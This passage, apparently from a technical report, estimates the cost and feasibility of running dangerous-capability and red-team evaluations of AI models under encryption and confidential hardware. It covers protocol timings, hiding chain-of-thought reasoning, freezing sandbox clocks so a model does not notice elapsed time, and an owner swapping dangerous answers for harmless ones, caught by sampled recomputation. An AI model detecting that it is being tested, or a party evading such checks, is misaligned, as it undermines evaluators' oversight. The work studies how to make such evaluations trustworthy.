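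The parties can hide the pattern by making every session look the same. If they always ran 30 turns, with 1,000 output tokens per turn (enough for the final report) and 2,000 tokens per tool result, the 20-call task would take about 12 days instead of 2.5 at the rates in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. If the evaluator instead spread the report over four turns and limited every turn to 250 output tokens, the total would fall to about 3.4 days. Hiding the pauses takes much less time. If the evaluator waits ten minutes after every turn, whichever tool is used, 30 turns add five hours.

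Padding in the middle of a session, unlike padding at the end of an answer, leaves dummy tokens in the cache that the model would read at the next turn. The parties would have to mask them in the softmax, as with rejected draft tokens, which adds at least one multiplication. Masked dummies still take up memory, and with 30 turns of 3,000 tokens, Cachemir's cache would need about 1.5 TB. The dummies also leave gaps in the position numbers, so the model would treat neighbouring passages as further apart than they are.

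Cachemir's slow prefill has one benefit here. If the model reads and writes one token per step, and the owner returns scores after every step, the owner can't tell a tool result from the model's own output. The owner sees 27,000 identical steps, perhaps with some pauses, which the evaluator can fill with dummy steps.

### Human testers, time limits and hidden reasoning

Red-teamers try to make a model break its rules, and they choose each message after reading the last answer. At 33 seconds per token, a 300-token answer takes 2.75 hours. A tester would get through about three exchanges in a working day, and a ten-message conversation would take more than three working days. The protocol would have to be 330 times faster to produce an answer in 30 seconds.

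Testers could keep 20 conversations open at once, but without batching they would need 160 GPUs, eight per conversation. They could also stop a refusal after its first 20 tokens, which take only 11 minutes to generate, though this would show the owner that the answer wasn't worth finishing. A more practical option is to have a second language model, running unencrypted on the evaluator's machines, write the attack messages, so no person has to wait for the replies. The result would then depend partly on how good the automated attacker is, and it might miss an approach that an experienced person would try.

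Time limits need adjusting too. A two-hour limit would run out before the model finished its first 250-token command, which takes 2.3 hours to write. The evaluator can set the limit in tokens and freeze the sandbox while the model writes. If the model normally produces 50 tokens per second, the sandbox's clock should advance by five seconds for that command. This also keeps logins from expiring and the model from noticing that hours have passed. Freezing the sandbox doesn't work for tasks that involve live websites or other people, because they can't be paused.

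Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and the provider hides this reasoning from users or only summarizes it. Under secure computation, every reasoning token requires a full decoding step. If the model wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens before each of the 20 tool calls, this would add 15 days to the 2.5 days in the example.

When the evaluator chooses the tokens, it also reads all the reasoning. This is useful for a test of deception, but the model's owner may refuse because a competitor could use the reasoning to train its own model. To hide the reasoning, the parties have to choose the tokens on secret shares. They would keep a secret bit that changes from 0 to 1 when the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, multiply each token's number by this bit, and reveal the product to the evaluator, which sees zeros until the reasoning ends. This adds one equality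 test and a couple of multiplications per token, very little compared with the rest of the step, but the evaluator still learns how long the reasoning was.

Some services also delete the reasoning from the context before the next turn. A faithful test would have to do the same, discarding the cache from the start of the reasoning onwards and processing the visible part of the answer again. For a 250-token command, this takes two blocks, or just under three minutes.

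### Published tests

No published system appears to have run a multi-turn conversation or a tool call under secure computation. Das and colleagues audited work up to July 2026 and describe private text generation as a target that emerged only that year. The tests that generate text, including CryptoGen's, stop after one answer.

The models in these tests are also small for agent tasks. Das and colleagues find that the largest models run under conventional cryptographic protection have 13 billion parameters, while some production models have more than a trillion. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, they project minutes to hours of computation per token. The 6,000 output tokens in the example would take about four days at one minute per token and 250 days at one hour per token.

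Some work combines agents with privacy techniques but runs the language models without encryption. In *AgentCrypt* (2025), agents exchange and compute on encrypted data. For instance, if one agent asks another for a customer's credit score, the agents in between pass on a ciphertext they can't read. The project also includes a benchmark with several agents and turns.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests 21,600 sessions in which an agent answers questions about a patient through a tool-call interface. The agent runs on the small model GPT-5.4 nano and uses tools that alter the private values before it replies, within a fixed privacy budget. This limits what the questioner can learn about the patient, but the model holds the original values.

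## Faster designs that protect less

The protocols described so far keep every intermediate value hidden, which takes most of their running time. Several designs run much faster because they reveal shuffled or partial values to some machine, or assume that the weights are public. Others rely on a chip to protect both sides' secrets.

### Shuffled values in readable form

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computes matrix products on secret shares but avoids secure versions of softmax and GELU. Instead, the owner shuffles the shared numbers into a secret order, and the evaluator receives them in readable form. To find the softmax of (2, 1, 0.1), for example, the evaluator might see (0.1, 2, 1), compute (0.10, 0.66, 0.24) on its own computer and put the result back into shares. The parties then undo the shuffle on the shares and hold shares of (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). The evaluator doesn't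 learn which number belongs where, and a vector of 4,096 numbers has more than 2^43,250 possible orders.

The shuffle replaces hundreds of rounds with a few. For one layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers, PermLLM took 20 rounds and 0.12 seconds on a simulated connection of 1 Gbps with a 10 ms round trip. PUMA took about 1,500 rounds and 11.45 seconds. Generating text with ChatGLM-6B, a model with six billion parameters, took about 3 seconds per token on the same connection and about 7 seconds at 100 Mbps with a 20 ms round trip. Each token used about 20 MB. (The paper writes "Mb", but its transfer times only make sense in megabytes.)

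Token selection is fast too. The evaluator sees the shuffled scores for the whole vocabulary, picks one by any rule, and uses a private lookup to find out which token it chose. For 100,000 scores, this took 0.17 seconds on the faster connection.

The time per token stayed constant as the text grew, but the longest prompt had 62 tokens and every answer had 20. At 3 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take 100 minutes. The measured times are consistent with a single one-way network delay per round, so the model's 28 layers would add about 21 seconds of waiting per token between London and Virginia and 63 seconds between Washington and Beijing. The same answer would then take about 12 hours on the first route and 35 hours on the second.

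Like SIGMA, PermLLM needs an outside dealer. The parties hide numbers by adding noise about 100 times as large, which suits GPUs but is weaker than true secret sharing. The model owner publishes the scaling weights of the normalization layers, which make up less than 0.01% of the model. The main limitation, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is the non-standard assumption that shuffling hides the values.

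That assumption has not held up well. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffled internal values can reveal the original prompt almost perfectly to someone who has the weights, which in an evaluation is the model owner. PermLLM instead shows the values to the evaluator, who already knows the prompt, so the danger is to the weights. Two 2026 papers, *Shuffling is Not Enough* and *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, dispute that shuffling protects reliably. While these doubts remain, neither side of an evaluation should rely on shuffling.

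In *Fission*, several parties compute the matrix products under MPC, shuffle the results and reveal a different part to each outside machine. These machines compute the nonlinear functions on the readable values and return shares of the results. Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues (2025) report that *Fission* is 3 to 8 times faster than CrypTen at a length of 256 tokens, on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. For Llama-2-7B, a straight line through CrypTen's earlier timings gives about 280 seconds for one pass at this length. The same speedup would reduce that to between 35 and 95 seconds.

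Revealing only parts of the data limits what each machine can learn, but only if the machines don't pool what they see. In an evaluation, several independent organisations would have to run the machines, and none could collude with the model owner.

### When the weights are public

In *Cascade* (2025), Thomas and colleagues propose dividing the prompt's tokens among several machines. Each machine handles its own tokens, except in attention, where additional machines each compare one group of tokens with another.

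A further step combines the partial results exactly. Suppose a token's attention scores are 2, 1 and 0.1, and one machine has the first two while another has the third. The sums of the exponentials are about 10.1 and 1.1. Weighting each partial result by its machine's share of the total, about 90% and 10%, gives the same output as a softmax over all three scores.

Thomas and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds for a 128-token pass through BERT-base, with eight groups of tokens on 18 machines. PUMA took 33.9 seconds, and an ordinary run took 0.09 seconds. Their design sent 0.076 GB of traffic, compared with 10.8 GB for PUMA. A pass took 12.7 seconds through Llama-2-7B and 22.7 seconds through the 13-billion-parameter version. All of these times are for single passes, not for generating whole answers.

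The Llama timings used only two groups, so some machines received half of the prompt, but the evidence for privacy comes from settings with more groups. When a model trained to fill in the missing text received one of four groups of scattered single tokens, its reconstruction scored 0.70 out of 1 for overlap with the original. With eight groups, each made of runs of eight consecutive tokens, the score fell to 0.22. Each machine still receives its own tokens in readable form, though, and eight consecutive tokens can be enough to name a chemical or a target.

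Cascade also assumes that every machine knows the weights. So does the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026). The client sends a hidden query to two servers, and neither learns anything about it unless they collude. Even if the servers deviate from the protocol, the client can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

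Gupta, Katz and Miers report that their design runs 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and gives the servers almost no extra work compared with ordinary inference. With Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the 140 GB model.

Both designs assume public weights, so an owner that keeps its weights secret cannot use them. If the weights are public, an evaluator with enough hardware can more simply download them and run the tests on its own machines. The protocols would mainly help an evaluator that has to rent computers and wants to hide its prompts from the companies that run those computers.

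### Confidential GPUs

Trusted hardware runs the model with ordinary arithmetic, so the overhead comes from protecting the data as it moves. Current systems from Intel and Nvidia encrypt the CPU's memory and the links between chips, and they prevent the machine's operator from reading the GPU's memory. Before the model's owner sends the weights or the evaluator sends the prompts, each asks for an attestation, a signed measurement of the software the machine has loaded, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's key.

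*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown by running the same software on the same machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that offers confidential computing. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss shrank as answers got longer.

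Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40% of its performance. Every command that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a decoding step in the test program sends about 181 of them. Sending these commands one by one made the step 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded the whole step and sent it as a single command, the step was only 4% slower.

Chrapek and Copik (2025) found a similar pattern in *Confidential LLM Inference*, with a loss of 4 to 8% on H100 GPUs that shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same bottleneck on the newer H200. A single agent task, which runs one prompt and generates one token at a time, is therefore the least favourable case. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests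 in confidential mode, so an evaluator may have to run fewer prompts at once.

The table compares these results with the cryptographic systems. The last two rows assume a model that normally writes 50 tokens per second.

| Method | Model | Seconds per token | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | 84 | 47 hours |
| FHE with a mostly public prompt, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-2-7B | 33 | 18 hours |
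| SIGMA with a cache, keys already delivered (estimate) | LLaMA-7B | about 4.5 | 2.5 hours |
| PermLLM, 10 ms round trip | ChatGLM-6B | 3 | 100 minutes |
| Confidential GPU, 3% overhead | 50 tokens per second | 0.021 | 41 seconds |
| Confidential GPU, 40% overhead | 50 tokens per second | 0.033 | 67 seconds |

Even with badly configured software, the confidential GPU would be about 90 times faster than PermLLM and 1,000 times faster than the quicker FHE system. It can also run much larger models. However, Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware's protection works and measure only its effect on speed.

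### Combining hardware and cryptography

Some designs put only part of the work in an enclave, so that fewer chips have to be trustworthy.

In Bifrost (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a GPU outside the trusted hardware computes matrix products on FHE ciphertexts. An enclave in the CPU decrypts the results, computes the nonlinear functions directly and encrypts the values again, which replaces bootstrapping. A variant called Bifrost+ processes the whole prompt inside the enclave and uses encryption only for decoding.

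Chen, Qin and colleagues project a 9.9-fold reduction in latency for Llama-3-8B, using an earlier system's estimation method. In runs with real encryption, Bifrost+ cut the time to the first token by a factor of 15 to 53 on Qwen3, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Even with the projected speedup, Bifrost would be far slower than a confidential GPU, but it does not require trusting the GPU.

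*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, which uses masks instead of FHE. Talaria keeps the prompt and the cache in an enclave and the weights on an ordinary GPU. Suppose the weight is 7 and the hidden number is 42. The enclave sends 5 to the GPU in advance and gets 35 back. For this token, it picks a secret multiplier, 3, adds 3 × 5 = 15 to the hidden number and sends 57. The GPU returns 57 × 7 = 399. The enclave subtracts 3 × 35 = 105 and gets 294, which is 42 × 7.

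The real system works with vectors, and the enclave gets too few precomputed products to work out the weights from them. In tests, an attack that normally recovered over 97.5% of the tokens recovered an average of 1.34%, and the model's output did not change. However, the masks are combinations of a limited public set, so the claim that they hide the prompt needs an independent check. The enclave also handles the unmasked inputs and outputs of every matrix product, so the weights are safe only if the enclave is secure.

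Distance matters again in this design because the enclave and the GPU must exchange data at least four times per layer. With one in London and the other in Virginia, network delay would add about nine seconds per token for a 32-layer model, so the parties would need to put them in the same building.

### What rival parties could accept

Confidential GPUs are the practical choice for an AI company and an evaluator that both trust the chipmakers. The mutually secret test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite described at the start used an enclave. Rival states have more reason to doubt the hardware. Both would have to believe that no government can obtain the manufacturer's signing key or knows of a hidden flaw, and China would find that hard to believe if the chips were American.

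Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and supply-chain tampering from their threat model, as is usual for this kind of design. But a state that hosts the machine could try all three to get the other side's secret.

| Design | Who or what else the parties must trust | Suitable for rivals with secret weights? |
|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | A dealer, and shuffling | No, unless shuffling proves secure |
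| Fission | Several outside machines, and shuffling | No, for the same reason |
| Cascade | Machines that don't pool their data | No, the weights are public |
| Gupta, Katz and Miers | Two servers that don't collude | No, the weights are public |
| Talaria | The enclave's manufacturer and host | Only if both sides trust the enclave |
| Bifrost | The CPU's manufacturer and host | Only if both sides trust the CPU |
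| Confidential GPU | Manufacturers of the CPU and GPU, and the host | Only if both sides trust the chips |

The owner also has more to lose from a break-in than the evaluator does. The evaluator can replace a leaked test at some expense, but the owner can't take back stolen weights. The owner would therefore probably insist on hosting the hardware, which would leave the evaluator with most of the remaining risk.

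### Recomputing a sample

An owner that broke into its own enclave could read the prompts and replace dangerous answers with harmless ones. The evaluator can check for this by generating all the answers in the enclave and then recomputing a few of them cryptographically. In the second run, the owner can't read the prompts, so it doesn't know which answers to change.

Checking an answer is much faster than generating it. The evaluator already has the complete text, so the parties can process it in blocks and get the model's scores at every position. At the rates in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, checking a 2,000-token answer to a 500-token prompt takes about 28 minutes, compared with 18 hours to generate it. The evaluator then checks whether the recorded tokens fit the scores, allowing for a few mismatches from approximation errors.

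If the owner altered a fraction f of the answers, a random sample of k answers would miss all of them with probability

(1 − f)^k.

If 10% of the answers are altered, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one altered answer and takes about 14 hours to recompute. If only 1% are altered, that chance falls to 26%, and the evaluator would need to sample about 300 answers to raise it to 95%. The evaluator should pick the sample after the enclave has returned all the answers, and should pad the texts to the same length.

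*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using private inference to verify a provider's work. One of its protocols, run with SIGMA, is about 15 times faster on a single pass of Llama-2-7B than the best zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct), but its guarantee is weaker. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has helped develop CommitLLM, a protocol for open-weight models in which a provider commits to its computation while serving on ordinary GPUs and an auditor checks it afterwards.

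Recomputation wouldn't catch an owner who used the same weaker model in both runs, because the answers would match. It also can't undo a leak, so the evaluator could keep its few most dangerous prompts out of the enclave and run them only under cryptography.

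## What a full dangerous-capability suite would cost

A dangerous-capability suite tests a model for skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a company network or planning the production of a biological weapon. Evaluators usually run every task several times, and many tasks let the model use millions of tokens per attempt. At the speeds of today's secure protocols, a suite could take anywhere from two days to 80 years, depending on how many tokens it uses.

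### Token budgets in real evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published how many attempts and tokens it allows in several of its tests. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model got ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model completed the attack in three of them. AISI also uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. On the harder ones, each recent model got five attempts of up to 50 million tokens.

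McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) combined these cyber tests with five public benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran every task in the public benchmarks five times with feedback on whether the answer was correct and five times without.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Token limit per attempt | Usual limit elsewhere or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
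| The Last Ones | 1 | 10 | 100 million | – |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 5 | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 100 | 5 | 30 million | 0.5–16 million |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 86 | 5 | 10 million | 0.9–7.3 million |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 12 | 5 | 10 million | 1 million |
| HealthBench, medicine | 100 | 5 | 10 million | 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 100 | 5 | 5 million | 64,000 |

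Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are the closest of these to question sets in biology and chemistry, because the model answers without tools.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a skilled person at least eight hours (METR, 2026). Each model runs about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. The rule is based on 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of AISI's own.

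An evaluator can't simply lower these limits to save time. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. On other tests, a larger budget adds little. The scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, yet simulating larger budgets hardly improved its score.

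### How much of a budget is new text

The limits count every token the model reads or writes, including its reasoning. Agent programs normally resend the whole conversation with every call, so the same log file can count hundreds of times. Ordinary servers cache the repeated tokens and need little computation to process them again. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gives each agent 5 million tokens, counts a cached input token as a tenth of a new one and an output token as two new input tokens.

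A secure protocol that keeps its key-value cache between calls doesn't process old text again either, so its running time depends only on the new tokens. The budgets that McFadyen and colleagues set are totals that combine input and output, but the earlier example of an agent session gives a way to estimate the split. Suppose the task starts with 1,000 tokens, and at every call the model writes 250 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The context grows by 1,250 tokens per call, so n calls use about

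625n² + 625n

tokens of the budget. A limit of 2.5 million lasts for about 63 calls, in which the model reads about 63,000 new tokens and writes about 16,000.

In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the program replaces older text with a summary once the context passes 130,000 tokens. In this example, that first happens after 104 calls and 6.8 million tokens, and the context then starts growing again. A limit of 50 million tokens therefore lasts nearly 800 calls. Over those calls, the model reads about 800,000 new tokens and writes about 200,000, so only 2% of the 50 million is new text.

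The 250 tokens per call are probably too few for a model that reasons at length. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

### The cost model

The number of tokens a suite needs is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt,

calculated once for input and once for output, because the two take very different amounts of time. The most useful published rates are still those in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, 85 seconds to read 128 encrypted tokens and 33 seconds to write one, on a cluster of eight RTX 4090 GPUs. The time on one cluster is then

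0.66 seconds × input tokens + 33 seconds × output tokens.

Multiplying the hours by eight gives GPU-hours. The table assumes a rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, and the last column scales in proportion to that price. The traffic figures are based on the ciphertext sizes in *Cachemir*. An output token takes about 14 MB, and a block of 128 input tokens fills 16 ciphertexts of 10 MB.

| | Time on one cluster | GPU-hours | Traffic | Cost |
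|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million input tokens | 7.7 days | 1,500 | 1.3 TB | $1,500 |
| One million output tokens | 382 days | 73,000 | 14 TB | $73,000 |

Sending 14 TB over 382 days takes about 3.4 Mbps, which many home connections can carry. The earlier estimate for an interactive protocol was a petabyte.

For a fully secret test these rates are probably optimistic, for the reasons given earlier.

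### Multiple-choice questions

A suite of 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 256 tokens needs only one attempt per question, because a single prefill gives the scores for the letters A to D, which show how likely each answer is. Each question fills two blocks of 128 tokens, so the suite takes 47 hours on one cluster, or about 380 GPU-hours, $380 and 320 GB of traffic. If the owner withholds the scores, choosing the top token under encryption at CutMax's speed adds about 4.6 seconds per question, or a little over an hour in total.

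In this version of the test, the model answers without reasoning first, and many current models do better on hard questions when they can reason. McFadyen and colleagues chose their limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens because earlier work found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. If the model used all 16,000, one question would take six days and 1,000 questions almost 17 years on one cluster. Even with 500 reasoning tokens per question, the suite would take more than six months. The two-day version therefore mainly tests recall, and a low score wouldn't show that a reasoning model is safe.

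### Long written answers

A test of written answers might use 100 prompts with five attempts at each, as McFadyen and colleagues did on HealthBench. If each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer 2,000, the model writes a million tokens, which takes 382 days and 73,000 GPU-hours on one cluster. Processing the prompts adds two days, or nine hours if the five attempts share one cache.

A detailed laboratory protocol with some reasoning could easily reach 10,000 tokens. At that length, each answer takes 3.8 days and the suite takes more than five years.

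The evaluator may not need all five attempts at every prompt. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a program that stops repeating a task when the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough or no longer changes. It saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in tests on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. A saving of 57% would cut the 382 days to 164. But a plan with five attempts per prompt has fewer repeats to cut, and AISI warns that leaner designs may save less. The program also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. Success rates would often be that low in a suite that looks for rare dangerous answers.

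### Agent tasks

The next table applies the estimate of new tokens to AISI's cyber tests. The 355 attempts consist of five for each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks.

| Suite | Written per attempt | Read per attempt | Time per attempt | Whole suite on one cluster | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 attempts, 2.5 million token limit | 16,000 | 63,000 | 6.6 days | 6.4 years | 450,000 |
| 355 attempts, 50 million token limit | 200,000 | 800,000 | 82 days | 80 years | 5.6 million |
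| 10 attempts at The Last Ones, 100 million token limit | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 165 days | 4.5 years | 320,000 |

These figures assume that every attempt uses its whole budget, but many don't, because an attempt with feedback ends when the model succeeds. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive just under $60. If token use is proportional to cost, the average run uses about a sixth as many tokens as the longest, and the estimate falls from 80 years to about 13. The evaluator can't plan on the shorter time, because it doesn't know in advance which attempts will be long.

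METR's longest tasks are similarly demanding. Eight attempts at each of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more (248 attempts in total) would take about 12 years on one cluster, at 10 million tokens per attempt.

Without a cache between calls, the parties would process the full 50 million tokens at every attempt, and reading alone would take more than a year. But at the 17 GB per 1,024 tokens reported for Cachemir, the cache for a context of 130,000 tokens takes about 2.2 TB, which would not fit in memory. The eight RTX 4090s have 192 GB in total, and the server in the test had 1 TB of main memory. Moving the cache in and out of storage would take time that the table leaves out, so the evaluator would probably have to summarize the context much earlier than an ordinary program does.

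*Agent in a Bottle* allows each agent ten hours, which would be enough for only about 1,100 output tokens, so the evaluator would have to set the limit in tokens, as described earlier.

### What more clusters can shorten

If the evaluator rents C clusters, the running time is at least the larger of two numbers:

- the time for the whole suite on one cluster, divided by C
- the time for the longest single attempt.

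One cluster would take 382 days to finish the 500 written answers, 100 clusters would take 3.8 days, and 500 clusters (4,000 GPUs) would take about 18 hours. Using more than 500 would save no more time, because each answer would already have its own cluster. The total GPU-hours and cost are the same in all three cases.

Agent tasks reach this limit sooner. With ten clusters, the ten attempts at The Last Ones take 165 days, and an eleventh cluster wouldn't shorten that. According to AISI, no model finished that test with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even the shortest successful attempt would take about seven weeks. In MirrorCode, a test in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. By the same estimate, a billion-token run would take four and a half years, however many GPUs the parties had.

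Adding GPUs to one cluster speeds up decoding only a little. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, one block of a decoding step took 1.18 seconds on four GPUs and 1.03 on eight, because the team spread only the matrix products over the GPUs. If part of the time is fixed and the rest halves with every doubling of GPUs, an unlimited number would still need about 28 seconds per token, compared with 33 on eight GPUs. A 10,000-token answer would then take 3.2 days instead of 3.8.

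An evaluator with many clusters can also replace one long attempt with ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total number of tokens and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. With ten short attempts instead of one long one, the share of solved questions rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum. The advantage of splitting was also smaller for newer models. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, also finds that extra tokens in one long run have a different effect from extra runs. Splitting attempts can therefore reduce the time needed to run a question set, but an agent that has to explore a network step by step needs most of its budget in one run.

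### From seven billion parameters to a frontier model

All these estimates are for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, which is far smaller than the models that evaluators worry about. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, 150 times as many as a 7B model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 therefore uses only 49 billion parameters per token, seven times as many as a 7B model.

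The relevant number of the two depends on whether the owner may see the router's choice. That choice depends on the text, so the owner could learn a lot about the prompt from a record of the experts used at every layer for every token. The owner could run candidate prompts in the clear and compare the records, as it could with the lengths of tool results. Under FHE, the owner can't see the choice in any case, because the router's output is encrypted.

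The direct way to hide the router's choice is to run every expert and use secret bits to select the right result, as PUMA does with the pieces of GELU. Suppose four experts return 3, 8, 5 and 1, and the router picks the second. Multiplying the results by the hidden bits 0, 1, 0 and 0 and adding them up gives 8. The owner doesn't learn which expert the router picked, but it has computed all four, so the model loses the reduction in computation that a mixture of experts is meant to provide.

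No published system has run a model of this size under cryptography, so these figures are extrapolations. If time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each token would take nearly four minutes with only the active experts and 83 minutes with all of them. A 2,000-token answer would take 5.3 days or 115 days, respectively.

This may be too pessimistic, because not all of the time depends on the weights. In a decoding step of Llama-2-7B, computing the attention scores, the softmax and the product with the values takes 0.63 of the 1.03 seconds per block. The steps that use weight matrices take the other 0.40 seconds. If only these steps grew with the number of weights, a decoding step would take 3.3 times as long counting only the active experts and 59 times as long, or about 32 minutes per token, counting all of them. There is a little evidence for this kind of growth, since the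 feed-forward blocks of Llama-3-8B have 30% more weights than those of Llama-2-7B and took 24% longer in the same test. But a larger model also has more layers and longer vectors, which slow down attention too, so the true figures are probably between these estimates and the earlier ones.

Memory is another obstacle. If the encoded weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take 300 GB, those of Mistral Large 4 would take about 40 TB, enough to fill roughly 500 A100s. The extrapolated times assume the weights are already on the GPUs.

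In interactive protocols, hiding the choice of experts adds computation and traffic, but the parties can run all the experts in the same rounds, so the delay between Washington and Beijing would matter no more than before. They would have to compute every expert's activation functions, which could be about 21 times as many as the plaintext model computes. With masked weights, as in SIGMA, each party would also have to send or store about 8.4 TB for the weights alone.

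### The same suites in plaintext

AISI reports that the most expensive run cost just under $60, which gives a rough plaintext price. Under the weights in *Agent in a Bottle*, a 50-million-token attempt with 800,000 new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs as much as about 6 million new input tokens. At $60, this is about $10 per million new input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. These prices are for frontier models, while the secure costs below are for a 7B model, so the table understates the difference between plaintext and secure costs.

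| Suite | Plaintext, frontier model | Secure, 7B model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions | about $3 | $380 | about 150 |
| 500 written answers of 2,000 tokens | about $23 | $74,000 | about 3,300 |
| 355 hacking attempts at the 50 million token limit | up to $21,000 | up to $5.6 million | about 260 |

The ratio of secure to plaintext cost is highest for written answers because a secure protocol takes 50 times as long to write a token as to read one, while a plaintext service charges only twice as much. The ratio is lower for agent tasks because a plaintext service charges for re-reading the conversation at every call, and the secure protocol doesn't have to process it again.

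The difference in time is larger. In plaintext, a model that writes 50 tokens per second produces the 200,000 output tokens of a long hacking attempt in a little over an hour, plus the time its tools need. Under encryption, the attempt would take 82 days. On confidential GPUs, it would take only a few percent longer than in plaintext.

### Which suites are feasible now

Suppose the evaluator has 30 days and ten clusters of eight GPUs, which is 300 cluster-days, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how many times faster the protocol would have to be for each suite to fit within that limit. The last two columns are extrapolations that multiply the time by 7 and by 150.

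| Suite | Cluster-days, 7B model | Speedup needed, 7B model | Speedup needed, 49 billion active parameters | Speedup needed, all 1.05 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 2 | none | none | none, but only just |
| 500 written answers of 2,000 tokens | 384 | 1.3 | 9 | 190 |
| 355 hacking attempts, 2.5 million token limit | 2,300 | 8 | 55 | 1,200 |
| 10 attempts at The Last Ones | 1,650 | 5.5 | 39 | 830 |
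| 355 hacking attempts, 50 million token limit | 29,300 | 98 | 680 | 15,000 |

Multiple-choice questions without reasoning are feasible now for a small model, and perhaps for a much larger one if the parties have enough GPU memory to hold the weights. The written answers for a 7B model are slightly over the limit at five attempts per prompt, but three attempts per prompt would take about 230 cluster-days, which is within it.

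The parties could also finish them with SIGMA if they trusted an outside dealer and put their servers in the same building. At the estimated 4.5 seconds per token, one pair of machines would generate a million tokens in 52 days, and two pairs would take 26. By the earlier estimate, the dealer would have to start delivering the keys about eight weeks before the evaluation.

Even with unlimited GPUs, the longest agent tasks would need faster decoding. One attempt in the 50-million-token suite takes 82 days, so finishing in 30 days requires a decoding step at least 2.7 times faster. The Last Ones requires one 5.5 times faster. With all the experts of Mistral Large 4, these factors rise to about 410 and 830.

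An evaluator could instead lower the token limit and accept a weaker test. Lowering it from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens reduces the speedup needed for the hacking tasks from 98 to 8. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The lower limit would reduce such a model's measured success rate by about 23 points. Newer models gain more from high token limits than older ones, so the reduction would probably be greatest for the models that most need testing.
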